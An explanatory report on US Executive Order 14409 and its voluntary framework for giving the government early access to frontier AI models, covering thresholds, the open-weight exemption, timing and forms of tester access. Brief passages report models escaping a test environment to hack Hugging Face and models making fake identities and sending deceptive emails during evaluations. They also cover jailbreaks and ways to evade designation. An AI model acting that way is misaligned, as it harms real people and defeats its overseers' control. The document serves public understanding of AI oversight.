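# Executive orders on sharing frontier AI models with governments before release

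## What it means to share a model with the government before release

Pre-release sharing means giving a government access to an artificial intelligence (AI) model before the developer releases it to outside users. In the United States, several developers were already doing this under agreements with the Commerce Department when President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order set up a voluntary process for developers of the most capable models to give the government up to 30 days of early access, and it disclaims any power to license AI models. Ten days later, the government used its separate powers over exports to force two models offline. A developer can therefore have strong reasons to share a model even when the law doesn't require it.

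### From the laboratory to the public

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at least as capable as the most advanced models of its time. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run it. Some developers release closed models, keeping the weights and letting outsiders use the model only through the developer's own service. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer can change or withdraw a closed model after release, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight one.

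Developers usually release a model in stages, first to their own staff, then sometimes to a few outside organisations, and finally to the general public. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, stopped at the second stage with a new model and had no plans to offer it to the general public. Its announcement of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), introduced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave it to 11 named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

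The reason was that software flaws take time to fix. Someone has to find and report the flaw, the program's maintainers have to write a patch, and users have to install it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, on a line of code that automated tools had run five million times. Anthropic reported both flaws to the maintainers and described them publicly only after patches were released. For many flaws that were still unpatched, it published a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that lets a company prove later what it knew without revealing it now. If the public had received the model on the same day, attackers could have searched for the same flaws while the maintainers were still working on patches.

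Time before release also lets a developer improve its safeguards, such as trained refusals and filters, which keep users from accessing a model's dangerous abilities. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get around these safeguards, and the developer tries to fix the ones they find. Anthropic wanted better safeguards before making Mythos-class models widely available, and planned to try new ones first on a less dangerous Claude model. A developer can keep fixing jailbreaks in a closed model after release, but attackers can use each one until it is fixed. Fixes to an open-weight model largely have to be made before release, because users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

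Early access may give defenders only a short head start. By 5 May, four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as level with Mythos. A month of early access helps defenders only if they use it, and only until another developer, perhaps one outside any American process, releases a comparable model.

### The government bodies involved

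The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks. It is part of the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and utilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department's AI testing body and part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tests models for the British government and has no role under the American order.

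CAISI was receiving unreleased models well before June 2026. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden, and the Trump administration renamed it. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having already made similar ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It did this with about 30 staff, according to the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, cited in Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). Trump's order added a secret threshold under the NSA's control, a stated period of access and a government role in choosing the first outside users.

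### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, normally to executive branch officials and agencies. As Richards explains in *Executive Orders* (2021), an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on a power that Congress has delegated. A House of Representatives committee wrote in 1957 that these orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly", a passage reproduced in the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders*. The president can tell the director of the NSA to build a test, but generally can't make a private company submit to it unless a statute allows it.

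Executive orders are also easy to undo, since a later president can generally revoke them. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order, which had required some developers to report information to the government.

Trump invoked only the general authority of the Constitution and the laws in Executive Order 14409. He named no statute under which an agency could compel a developer to hand over a model.

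A government can involve itself in a release with more or less force, and the possibilities form a ladder of four steps:

| Step | What the developer must do | Legal effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing; it may share the model if it chooses | None |
| Duty to report | Give the government information, such as test results | Release can go ahead once the developer has reported |
| Duty to give access | Let government testers use the model before release | Release can go ahead after access, whatever the testers think |
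| Licensing | Obtain the government's permission | Release without permission is unlawful |

A law that requires developers to test their models does not by itself require them to give the government access, because they could run the tests themselves or hire someone else to do it.

The ladder measures legal duty but not pressure. Companies comply with requests for many reasons, including fear of a stricter rule. In early May, people at leading AI companies told Axios that they were cooperating with the White House, which Axios attributed partly to a wish to avoid "more draconian steps". The law firm Steptoe later suggested to its clients that companies that took part might face less scrutiny from regulators or sell to the government faster, though the order contains no promise of either.

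### From Mythos to the signature

Anthropic announced Mythos at an awkward time for the White House. The administration had spent its first year dismantling Biden's AI safety measures, and the Pentagon had recently designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Anthropic's technology for "any lawful purpose". Within a month, Axios, citing the New York Times, reported that the White House was considering an order to give the government a formal role in vetting new models. The options included a formal review, but some officials preferred that the government see new models first but not be able to block them.

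Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further in a television interview on 6 May. He wanted future models to reach the public only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", Federal News Network reported. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new medicine before a company may sell it, so the comparison describes licensing, the top step of the ladder.

The White House soon backed away from compulsory review. Shortly before the planned signing, E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* described a draft that would ask developers to submit certain models for voluntary review up to 90 days before release. The White House had invited AI executives to the Oval Office for the signing on 21 May, but Trump called it off hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and that it might get in the way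 of America's lead over China.

Fortune (2026) reported that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had lobbied against the draft. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's chief AI adviser until March, reportedly argued that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders, however, had written to Trump urging him to sign. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* relayed a further explanation from Politico, that the top chief executives could not come to the ceremony.

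Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found only two notable changes from the May draft. The order cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had pushed for 14, and added the Secretary of Commerce to the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, judged that Sacks had won a delay but lost the larger fight, because "practically the same document" became the order.

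The 90-day review in the draft order was voluntary, though accounts conflict. Gizmodo obtained the draft and printed it in full. Section 3 provides for a "voluntary framework", and the disclaimer about licensing matches the signed version word for word. BGR called both the 90-day and the 30-day windows voluntary, and Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) described the framework as voluntary on the day of the cancellation. Steptoe, however, wrote that the draft "reportedly" contained a mandatory review period, and contrasted this with the voluntary process in the signed order.

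Steptoe placed the planned signing in early May, when Hassett was talking about drug approval, so it may have combined an idea from then with a draft from two weeks later. Officials could have written a compulsory version earlier, but sharing was voluntary in the draft that Trump declined to sign on 21 May.

### Section 3, clause by clause

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the order's official text, published in the Federal Register. Much of it concerns defending government computers and prosecuting cybercrime, and section 3 covers early access to models. Newer federal documents may use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", because Trump made those the government's preferred terms in another order on 29 September, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

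Section 3 opens by setting a 60-day deadline and assigning the work jointly to the Secretary of the Treasury, the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA). They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Secretary of Commerce (acting through the director of NIST). CAISI does not appear by name. The word "shall" in this section applies only to officials, not to developers.

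Clause 3(a) requires the officials to create a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. They must also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model that falls within the early-access process. The order does not define this threshold and leaves the decision to the director of the NSA, in consultation with other agencies. NOTUS's *Trump Signs Order Aimed at Giving U.S. Early Access to Advanced AI* got both the agencies and the deadline wrong when it reported that CISA and NIST had 30 days to do the job. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company is not guaranteed to learn how its model scored.

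Clause 3(b), which contains the request, requires officials to work with AI developers to design "a voluntary framework". Under it, developers "would be able to", first, ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. The text has no procedure for a developer that never asks.

A developer can then give the government access to a covered model "for a period of up to 30 days", with no minimum. This review window comes before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", meaning the organisations allowed to use it ahead of the general public. Fortune (2026) and the law firm King & Spalding both described the window as falling before public release, which leaves out the partner stage. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and its partners a further three weeks, the public would get the model 51 days after the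 government did. Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The clause does not specify what testers should do with the model or what happens if they find something alarming.

Finally, a developer can work with the government to choose the trusted partners. Anthropic had picked its own for Mythos. The stated aims are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, and section 2 of the order includes measures that could serve them. It provides for a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate".

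Under clause 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of new AI models.

The order requests early access to models but does not require it. The White House's fact sheet from the day of signing, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), described it the same way, as did the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) in its advice to clients. The process therefore covers only developers who volunteer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline, if officials draw the criteria narrowly, or if the review is too short to reveal the risks.

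Clause 3(c) is a rule for reading section 3. It prevents anyone from citing that section as authority for a licence, but it takes away no power that an agency holds from another source, and section 5(a) expressly leaves existing legal authority intact. The export controls of June 2026 came from such a source. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, therefore went too far in reading the clause as explicitly forbidding an "FDA for AI". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, whom Lennett quoted, had the leverage from these other powers in mind when he wrote of the "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" around the order. Senator Bernie Sanders objected from the opposite side that a voluntary order does almost nothing to protect Americans.

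In early August an official told CBS News that the framework was complete (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The government has not published the framework.

Section 5 requires the agencies to work within the money that Congress has already appropriated. Under section 5(c), the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States, its agencies or its staff. If officials kept a model for 45 days, or were careless with a developer's secrets, the developer could not sue for breach of the order and would have to rely on a contract or some other law. A rural hospital could not use the order to demand early access to a covered model either.

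## Which models are covered

Early access under Executive Order 14409 applies only to covered frontier models. A developer can't tell from the order whether its model is covered, because the order leaves the definition to a secret test. Being covered doesn't oblige the developer to share the model.

### How a model gets the designation

Clause 3(a) of the order calls for a classified benchmark (a set of scored tasks) to measure "advanced cyber capabilities". Before setting the threshold, the director of the NSA must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. NIST is not on this list, but officials must consult it on section 3 as a whole.

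It is less clear who decides whether an individual model qualifies. Read literally, clause 3(a) only has the NSA director set the threshold. Clause 3(b) lets a developer ask "the Federal Government" whether its model qualifies, but names no official. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the director as having the final say on each model too. Liu objects that one official would then both set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

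The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities" either. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the definition to emerge from the classified process. Another firm, Ropes & Gray, warned clients that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. A company can ask about a model under development, but until it gets an answer it doesn't know whether to include a month of government access in its release schedule.

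Public test scores have not reliably predicted how officials treat a model. On CyberGym, a benchmark that measures whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, an updated version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% in June 2026 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. OpenAI released its update while export controls barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's model. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) included no explanation from the White House or OpenAI. Officials may have considered who would get each model, since OpenAI announced its update as part of its work with cybersecurity companies and researchers.

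Days later the government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of a newer model, GPT-5.6. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi quoted an Axios source who said officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. The classified threshold was not due until August, and in the meantime officials seem to have been comparing new models with Mythos, which already worried them.

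### What the August framework reportedly covers

On 4 August, White House officials took staff from leading AI companies through the August framework, the unpublished document that sets out the early-access process. According to Axios' *Scoop*, which relied on people briefed on the meetings, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

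*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, describes a narrower group of closed American models that show state-of-the-art cybersecurity and hacking abilities on performance benchmarks. The two accounts agree if officials mean hacking when they refer to national security risk, but the phrase could cover much more.

Ramkumar's sources expected the process to cover Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not have to take part. The sources also expected developers and the White House to disagree about which models are state of the art. Ramkumar wrote that companies with covered models "would have to voluntarily submit" them. Submission was voluntary, but industry executives thought it risky to skip the review, particularly if someone found a safety problem afterwards.

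The standard for "state of the art" also rises as models improve. Mythos Preview was among the best models at hacking in April 2026. A model with the same ability released in 2027 might be far behind the leaders and so fall outside the definition. It could still break into a hospital that had not updated its computers. One argument for exempting such a model is that defenders would have had a year to find flaws with equally good models. A threshold set at a fixed score on the NSA's benchmark would continue to cover it. Outsiders don't know whether the actual threshold is fixed or changes with the field, or how it fits with the wording of the August framework.

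The definition was still unclear to the public in the autumn. Liu wrote on 9 October that the order did not provide one, and four days later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models the framework covers among the unanswered questions.

### Compute, ability and revenue

The American order determines which models it covers by measuring their capabilities. Other rules use the computing power used to train a model or the revenue of its developer, and each criterion covers a different set of models.

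Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Biden's 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, a model with one trillion weights trained on 17 trillion tokens uses about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold. The Biden administration also used compute as a stand-in for ability in a later rule on exporting model weights, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations, and EU officials can also designate a model regardless of its compute, according to the AI Governance Handbook's *Frontier Models*.

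Developers can calculate training compute before training begins, so both the company and the government know early whether a model will be covered. But compute is only loosely related to danger. A compute threshold covers a huge model that is bad at hacking and misses a small one that is very good at it. A fixed threshold also works less well over time. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, well under the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips let more companies train large but unremarkable models that cross it.

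A developer could stay below a compute threshold by stopping training just short of it. It could also use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, to get much of the larger model's ability with a fraction of the compute. If the rule counted only the first training run, the developer could move some of the training into later fine-tuning.

Measured ability is much closer to what worries the government. A threshold based on ability covers a small model that can break into computers and leaves out a large one that can't. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that a benchmark that can measure when a model has become dangerous is a sounder basis for review than Biden's order was. This argument depends on the benchmark working, and Trump had told officials to build it only two days before the piece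 appeared.

Testing can start only once there is a model to test, so developers find out late whether they are covered. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A model may fail a task on the first attempt but succeed with better tools or a hundred more attempts, and a benchmark can't reveal abilities that its tasks don't require. Benchmarks also become less reliable over time. Once every leading model can do nearly all the tasks, the scores no longer separate the strongest models from the rest, and a model whose training data included the answers can score well without having the skill. Keeping the tasks secret helps keep the answers out of training data, which is a good reason to classify the test itself.

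A developer could keep its model's score down by submitting a version trained to refuse hacking tasks, or by submitting an early version and improving it afterwards. Under the American process, it can avoid designation more easily by not requesting an assessment.

A revenue threshold applies to the company, not the model. It is usually meant to spare small firms the cost of compliance, and accountants can check it without knowing anything about AI. California's 2025 law on frontier AI combines revenue with compute, putting heavier duties on developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Revenue alone would be a strange test for danger, because it would cover every model from a large company, however harmless, and miss a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had not yet sold anything. Inflation and growing sales of AI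 also push more companies over a fixed figure each year, including some that are far from the frontier. Few companies would turn away customers to stay under the threshold, but a company could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with little revenue. California's law prevents this kind of avoidance by counting the revenue of affiliates.

### Four invented models

The table applies three hypothetical rules, and the August framework as reporters described it, to four invented models. The compute rule covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the ability rule covers models that score at least 70 out of 100 on a hacking test, and the revenue rule covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

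| Model | Compute rule | Ability rule | Revenue rule | August framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron: large, closed, weak at hacking | Covered (3 × 10²⁶) | Not covered (40) | Covered ($2 billion) | Not covered |
| Wren: small, closed, strong at hacking | Not covered (5 × 10²⁴) | Covered (82) | Not covered ($20 million) | Covered, if 82 is state of the art |
| Magpie: open-weight, strong at hacking | Covered (2 × 10²⁶) | Covered (78) | Not covered ($300 million) | Not covered |
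| Kestrel 2: closed, an update of a covered model | Depends on the count (4 × 10²⁴ for the update, 2.04 × 10²⁶ in all) | Covered (85) | Covered ($10 billion) | Covered, if an update counts as a model |

Wren is the clearest argument for testing ability. It is better at hacking than Magpie, yet it used only a twentieth of the compute rule's threshold, and its developer is tiny. If the best models scored 95 a year later, Wren would still be above a fixed threshold of 70 but might no longer count as state of the art.

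A compute rule would require Heron's developer to deal with the government over a model that poses little danger of the kind the order addresses. The rule might still be worth having if officials were worried about abilities they had no test for.

Kestrel 2 raises the question of when an updated model becomes a new one. The order refers to "AI models" and does not explain this. Developers update their models often, and a modest amount of extra training can add substantial skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored high on CyberGym, was also an update. If every update counted as a new model, a developer that updated its model monthly and gave the full 30 days each time would almost always have a version under review. But a developer could share a weak version, release it, and add the dangerous skill later if no update counted.

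Combining rules also changes which models are covered. Covering any model that meets either the compute rule or the ability rule would include all four. Requiring both high compute and high revenue, roughly California's approach for its heavier duties, would cover Heron but not Wren or Magpie. It would cover Kestrel 2 only if the compute count included the original training.

### Why open-weight models are exempt

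The August framework exempts Magpie only because its developer releases it as an open model. The executive order has no exemption for open models, since clause 3(a) applies to "AI models" of any kind. Officials added the exemption in the framework, which also states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release, Axios reported. The Biden administration's export rule on model weights had already excluded publicly available models.

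The exemption for open-weight models may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal article *SCOOP* that officials had told companies at the 4 August meeting that they were considering adding these models. Xinhua, China's state news agency, similarly reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that people familiar with the matter thought open models might face review later if their abilities jumped.

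Nobody can recall an open model after release, so it makes sense not to try to restrict one at that point. But this is a poor reason to exempt open models from testing before release, when the developer can still delay or change them. Because an open model can't be recalled, a warning before release is worth more than it would be for a closed model.

The argument about foreign competition is stronger. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen, open models from the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. The process depends on companies wanting the US government's favor, and Chinese laboratories have little reason to seek it. If American developers of open models waited a month before each release and their Chinese rivals did not, American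 companies would lose time and the Chinese models would still be available worldwide. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

The exemption for open models makes a difference only when an open model is good enough at hacking to meet an ability threshold, since a weaker one would fall below it anyway. Officials could also point out that open models were not yet the most dangerous ones. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported in August that open models did not offer the same advanced capabilities as the top American ones. But that reason no longer applies to an open model that meets the threshold. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026)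 similarly argues that the distinction becomes harder to defend as open models approach closed ones in cyber ability.

Critics also worry that exempting open models gives China an advantage. Chan told Axios that there was "a huge overlap" between the best open models and the best Chinese ones, so a rule that exempts the best open models largely exempts the best Chinese models too. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former AI adviser in the Biden White House, thought the exemption could help Chinese open-source companies. They can release their models at once, while American competitors with closed models may have to wait for a review.

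Ending the exemption would do little about this, because Moonshot and Alibaba would not volunteer. The government would have to use other means to limit Chinese models in the United States. Axios listed several that the administration had considered. One was adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence. Another was letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Including open models would give officials early access to the American ones, from developers such as Nvidia. It would also remove an incentive to publish the weights of a dangerous model. Developers can currently take such a model out of the process that way, even though publishing weights is the only kind of release they can't undo.

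### Dangers other than hacking

The benchmark in clause 3(a) measures only cyber abilities, so it covers the risk of AI misuse in cyber attacks but not other dangers. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites several of these from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, including misuse of AI in chemical, biological and radiological attacks; malfunctions, such as people losing control of an advanced system; and broad effects on society, such as mass unemployment.

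A model that could guide someone through making a dangerous virus would therefore not be covered if it was only average at hacking. Biden's order set a separate, much lower compute threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The undefined phrase "national security risks" in the August framework might include biological weapons, but Ramkumar's account mentions only cybersecurity and hacking. The order does not stop CAISI from testing for other dangers under its own agreements with developers, but a poor result in those tests would not make a model covered.

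It made sense to start with hacking, because Mythos had just made the danger concrete and the NSA knows the field well. Cyber tests also tend to have clear results, because a model either breaks into the target machine or doesn't. Testers can't safely check whether a model's instructions for making a pathogen would work, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how well the model answers expert questions.

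Loss of control is harder to separate from hacking. In late July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its leading models had escaped a sealed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models between 9 and 13 July, according to Mitchell. A good cyber benchmark would probably show that models like these can break out of a test environment, but finding out whether they would try to do so without instructions takes a different kind of test. Review before release would also have come too late to prevent this incident, because OpenAI was still testing the models on its own systems when they escaped.

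## How a model is handed over and protected

A developer that chooses to take part in the process under Executive Order 14409 first asks the government whether its model is covered. It then gives officials access, releases the model to trusted partners, and finally releases it to the public. Officials have no deadline for deciding whether the model is covered. They can hardly decide without testing it, so they may need some access before the 30 days begin.

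At the August briefing, officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to public release as possible, Axios reported. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model can change a lot in its last month of development. Testers who receive it before then may study something quite different from what the public gets. But a late handover leaves the developer little time to fix whatever the testers find. A developer could ask its question early and share the model late, though the answer might be out of date by then.

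### When the 30 days run

The order's text counts the 30 days back from the planned release "to other trusted partners", and the word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner. The Federation of American Scientists memo describes the window the same way. Many accounts are less precise and place the window before public release, or simply before "release". They include the law firm WilmerHale's client alert, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, and reports by CBS News and by Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

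The dates of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launch show why it matters whether the 30-day window is counted back from the partner release or the broad one. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and had the government's go-ahead for a broad launch by 8 July. The August framework did not exist yet, so the launch did not follow the order's schedule. If it had, the window would have opened on 27 May and closed before any partner had the model. A window counted back from 8 July would have opened on 8 June, and partners would have been using the model for the last 12 days of it. If testers had found something alarming in those 12 days, it would have been too late to keep the model from the partners.

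The order does not define "trusted partner", so it is unclear when the window has to end. Developers often let a few customers or outside evaluators try a model before launch. If those count as partners, the government has to get access before they do. Axios reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign governments would qualify, and in October Conner still listed sharing with them as an open question. If UK AISI counted as a partner, the American window would have to close before British testing began, and a developer that gave each government a month would need two months instead of one.

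The access period also depends on the planned launch date, which can slip. "Up to 30 days" suggests that access should end on day 30 even if the launch is delayed by two weeks, but the order has no procedure for ending access.

### What the window costs in time

Anthropic's recent releases give a sense of how long 30 days is in this industry. Claude Fable is the version of Anthropic's most capable model that it offers to everyone. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) and AWS (2026), the Amazon cloud business that also sells access to it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, 69 days later. The table applies three window lengths to the second release and assumes that partners and the public get the model on the same day.

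| Length of window | Who proposed it | Opening date for a 9 November release | Share of the 69 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Some in the industry | 26 October | 20% |
| 30 days | The signed order | 10 October | 43% |
| 90 days | The May draft | 11 August | 130% |

These dates are illustrative and do not show that either model spent 30 days with the government. If Anthropic had given the full 90 days under the May draft, it would have had to hand over Fable 5.2 three weeks before it released Fable 5.1 to the public. Fable 5.2 would probably not have been close to finished by then, so Anthropic would have had to delay its launch or share an early version.

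A developer can train its next model while officials test the current one, so the 43% figure does not mean that a 30-day window slows development by 43%. If every release waited an extra 30 days, users would get each model a month later, but the gap between releases would still be 69 days. The developer would lose up to a month of sales of each model while it was new.

The actual delay may also be shorter than the window. Developers run their own safety tests on a nearly finished model, and the government can test it at the same time. If the company's tests take 20 days, a 30-day window adds 10 days. Apart from any delay, engineers have to set up access and answer the testers' questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint a dedicated liaison, as firms in other industries do for outside assessments.

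Thirty days would be generous for testers by past standards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days, or about 28 calendar days, as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that with three weeks or less, testers can run existing benchmarks and try simple attacks, but usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. The 14 days that some in the industry wanted would have been well under three weeks, and the actual window might be too, because the order sets a maximum but no minimum.

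### Forms of access

The order offers the government "access" without describing it. The word could mean anything from typing questions into a chat window to holding a copy of the weights.

In the simplest form of access, which researchers call black-box access, testers send prompts to the developer's servers and read the answers, as a customer would. This shows what a user could get from the model and whether known jailbreaks work, and it exposes little of the company's technology. But when the model fails to produce a working attack, testers can't easily tell whether it lacks the skill or is refusing to use it.

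A version without safeguards helps testers distinguish a model's capabilities from its safeguards. Developers can provide a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse, and can turn off the filters around it. Anthropic already sells something similar to approved customers. According to AWS, Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but with its full cyber and biology capabilities. Testers need both versions, because they might mistake good safeguards for a weak model if they had only Fable, and couldn't judge Fable's safeguards if they had only Mythos.

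Someone could use the unprotected version for a real attack. It can also do harm when its testers are honest. In July 2026, UK AISI gave models internet access and turned off important cyber safeguards for a set of evaluations. Nolan reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 then took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

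Testers can learn more if they have access to a model's internal workings. A limited form of this access gives them log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to choose each possible next word fragment. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only read answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A tester with log-probabilities can calculate the one-in-10,000 rate directly by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's fragments, but only if they already know which answer to look for.

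Deeper access lets testers see the model's activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works) and its gradients (which show how small changes inside the network would affect the output). Testers may also be able to fine-tune the model by training it further on their own examples, which can bring out an ability that the model would otherwise hide or refuse to use. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which attacks on a model's internals revealed dangerous capabilities that prompts alone had missed.

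These tools also reveal more to a spy or competitor. Log-probabilities can give away a model's size and parts of its design, and full access to the internals may let someone reconstruct some of the weights. The developer can reduce the risk by keeping the model on its own servers and letting testers use the tools remotely, or by inviting them to work on site.

The last possibility is to give the government the model's weights. Officials could then run any test for as long as they liked without the developer watching. This privacy matters for this order because its benchmark is classified. If officials sent the tasks to the company's ordinary servers, the company could record them, and staff without a security clearance might see them. Running the model on a classified government system avoids this, but it puts a copy of the weights, the company's most valuable asset, on computers the company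 doesn't control. Anyone who stole that copy could run the model indefinitely. A secure system that the developer operates and the government has approved might satisfy both sides, though it would take time to build.

An access agreement has to spell out what it includes, because researchers use the same terms differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside assessment of AI companies, includes the weights in "white-box" access but puts helpful-only models and fine-tuning in a separate category. Charnock and colleagues count access to a helpful-only model as black-box, and their definition of white-box access doesn't require the weights to leave the developer's servers.

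Testers also benefit from documents, such as descriptions of the training data, the safeguards and the company's own test results. Testers who know what the company has already tried can avoid repeating it, which matters when they have only 30 days. Some of this help takes the company very little effort. For example, OpenAI once confirmed to the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

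The government has not disclosed which form of access it uses under the order. WilmerHale told clients that they would have to negotiate what to provide and how officials would handle trade secrets and weights. In September, industry sources told Axios that they still didn't know who would review the models or have access to them. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access for minor updates and deeper access for large jumps in ability. By that standard, a model that officials designate for its advanced hacking skills would often warrant more than ordinary service access. But the order leaves the choice of access to the developer. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside testers often get only black-box access, and only as much as the developer chooses to give.

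### Storage, logs and limits on staff

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" protections, including some against insiders who might steal or leak a model. It also calls for requirements on "use". The NSA could test a model that is very good at hacking, but it could also use the model to gather foreign intelligence. Nothing in the public text limits the agency to testing, so any such limit would have to come from the "use" requirements, whether in the August framework or in an agreement with the developer.

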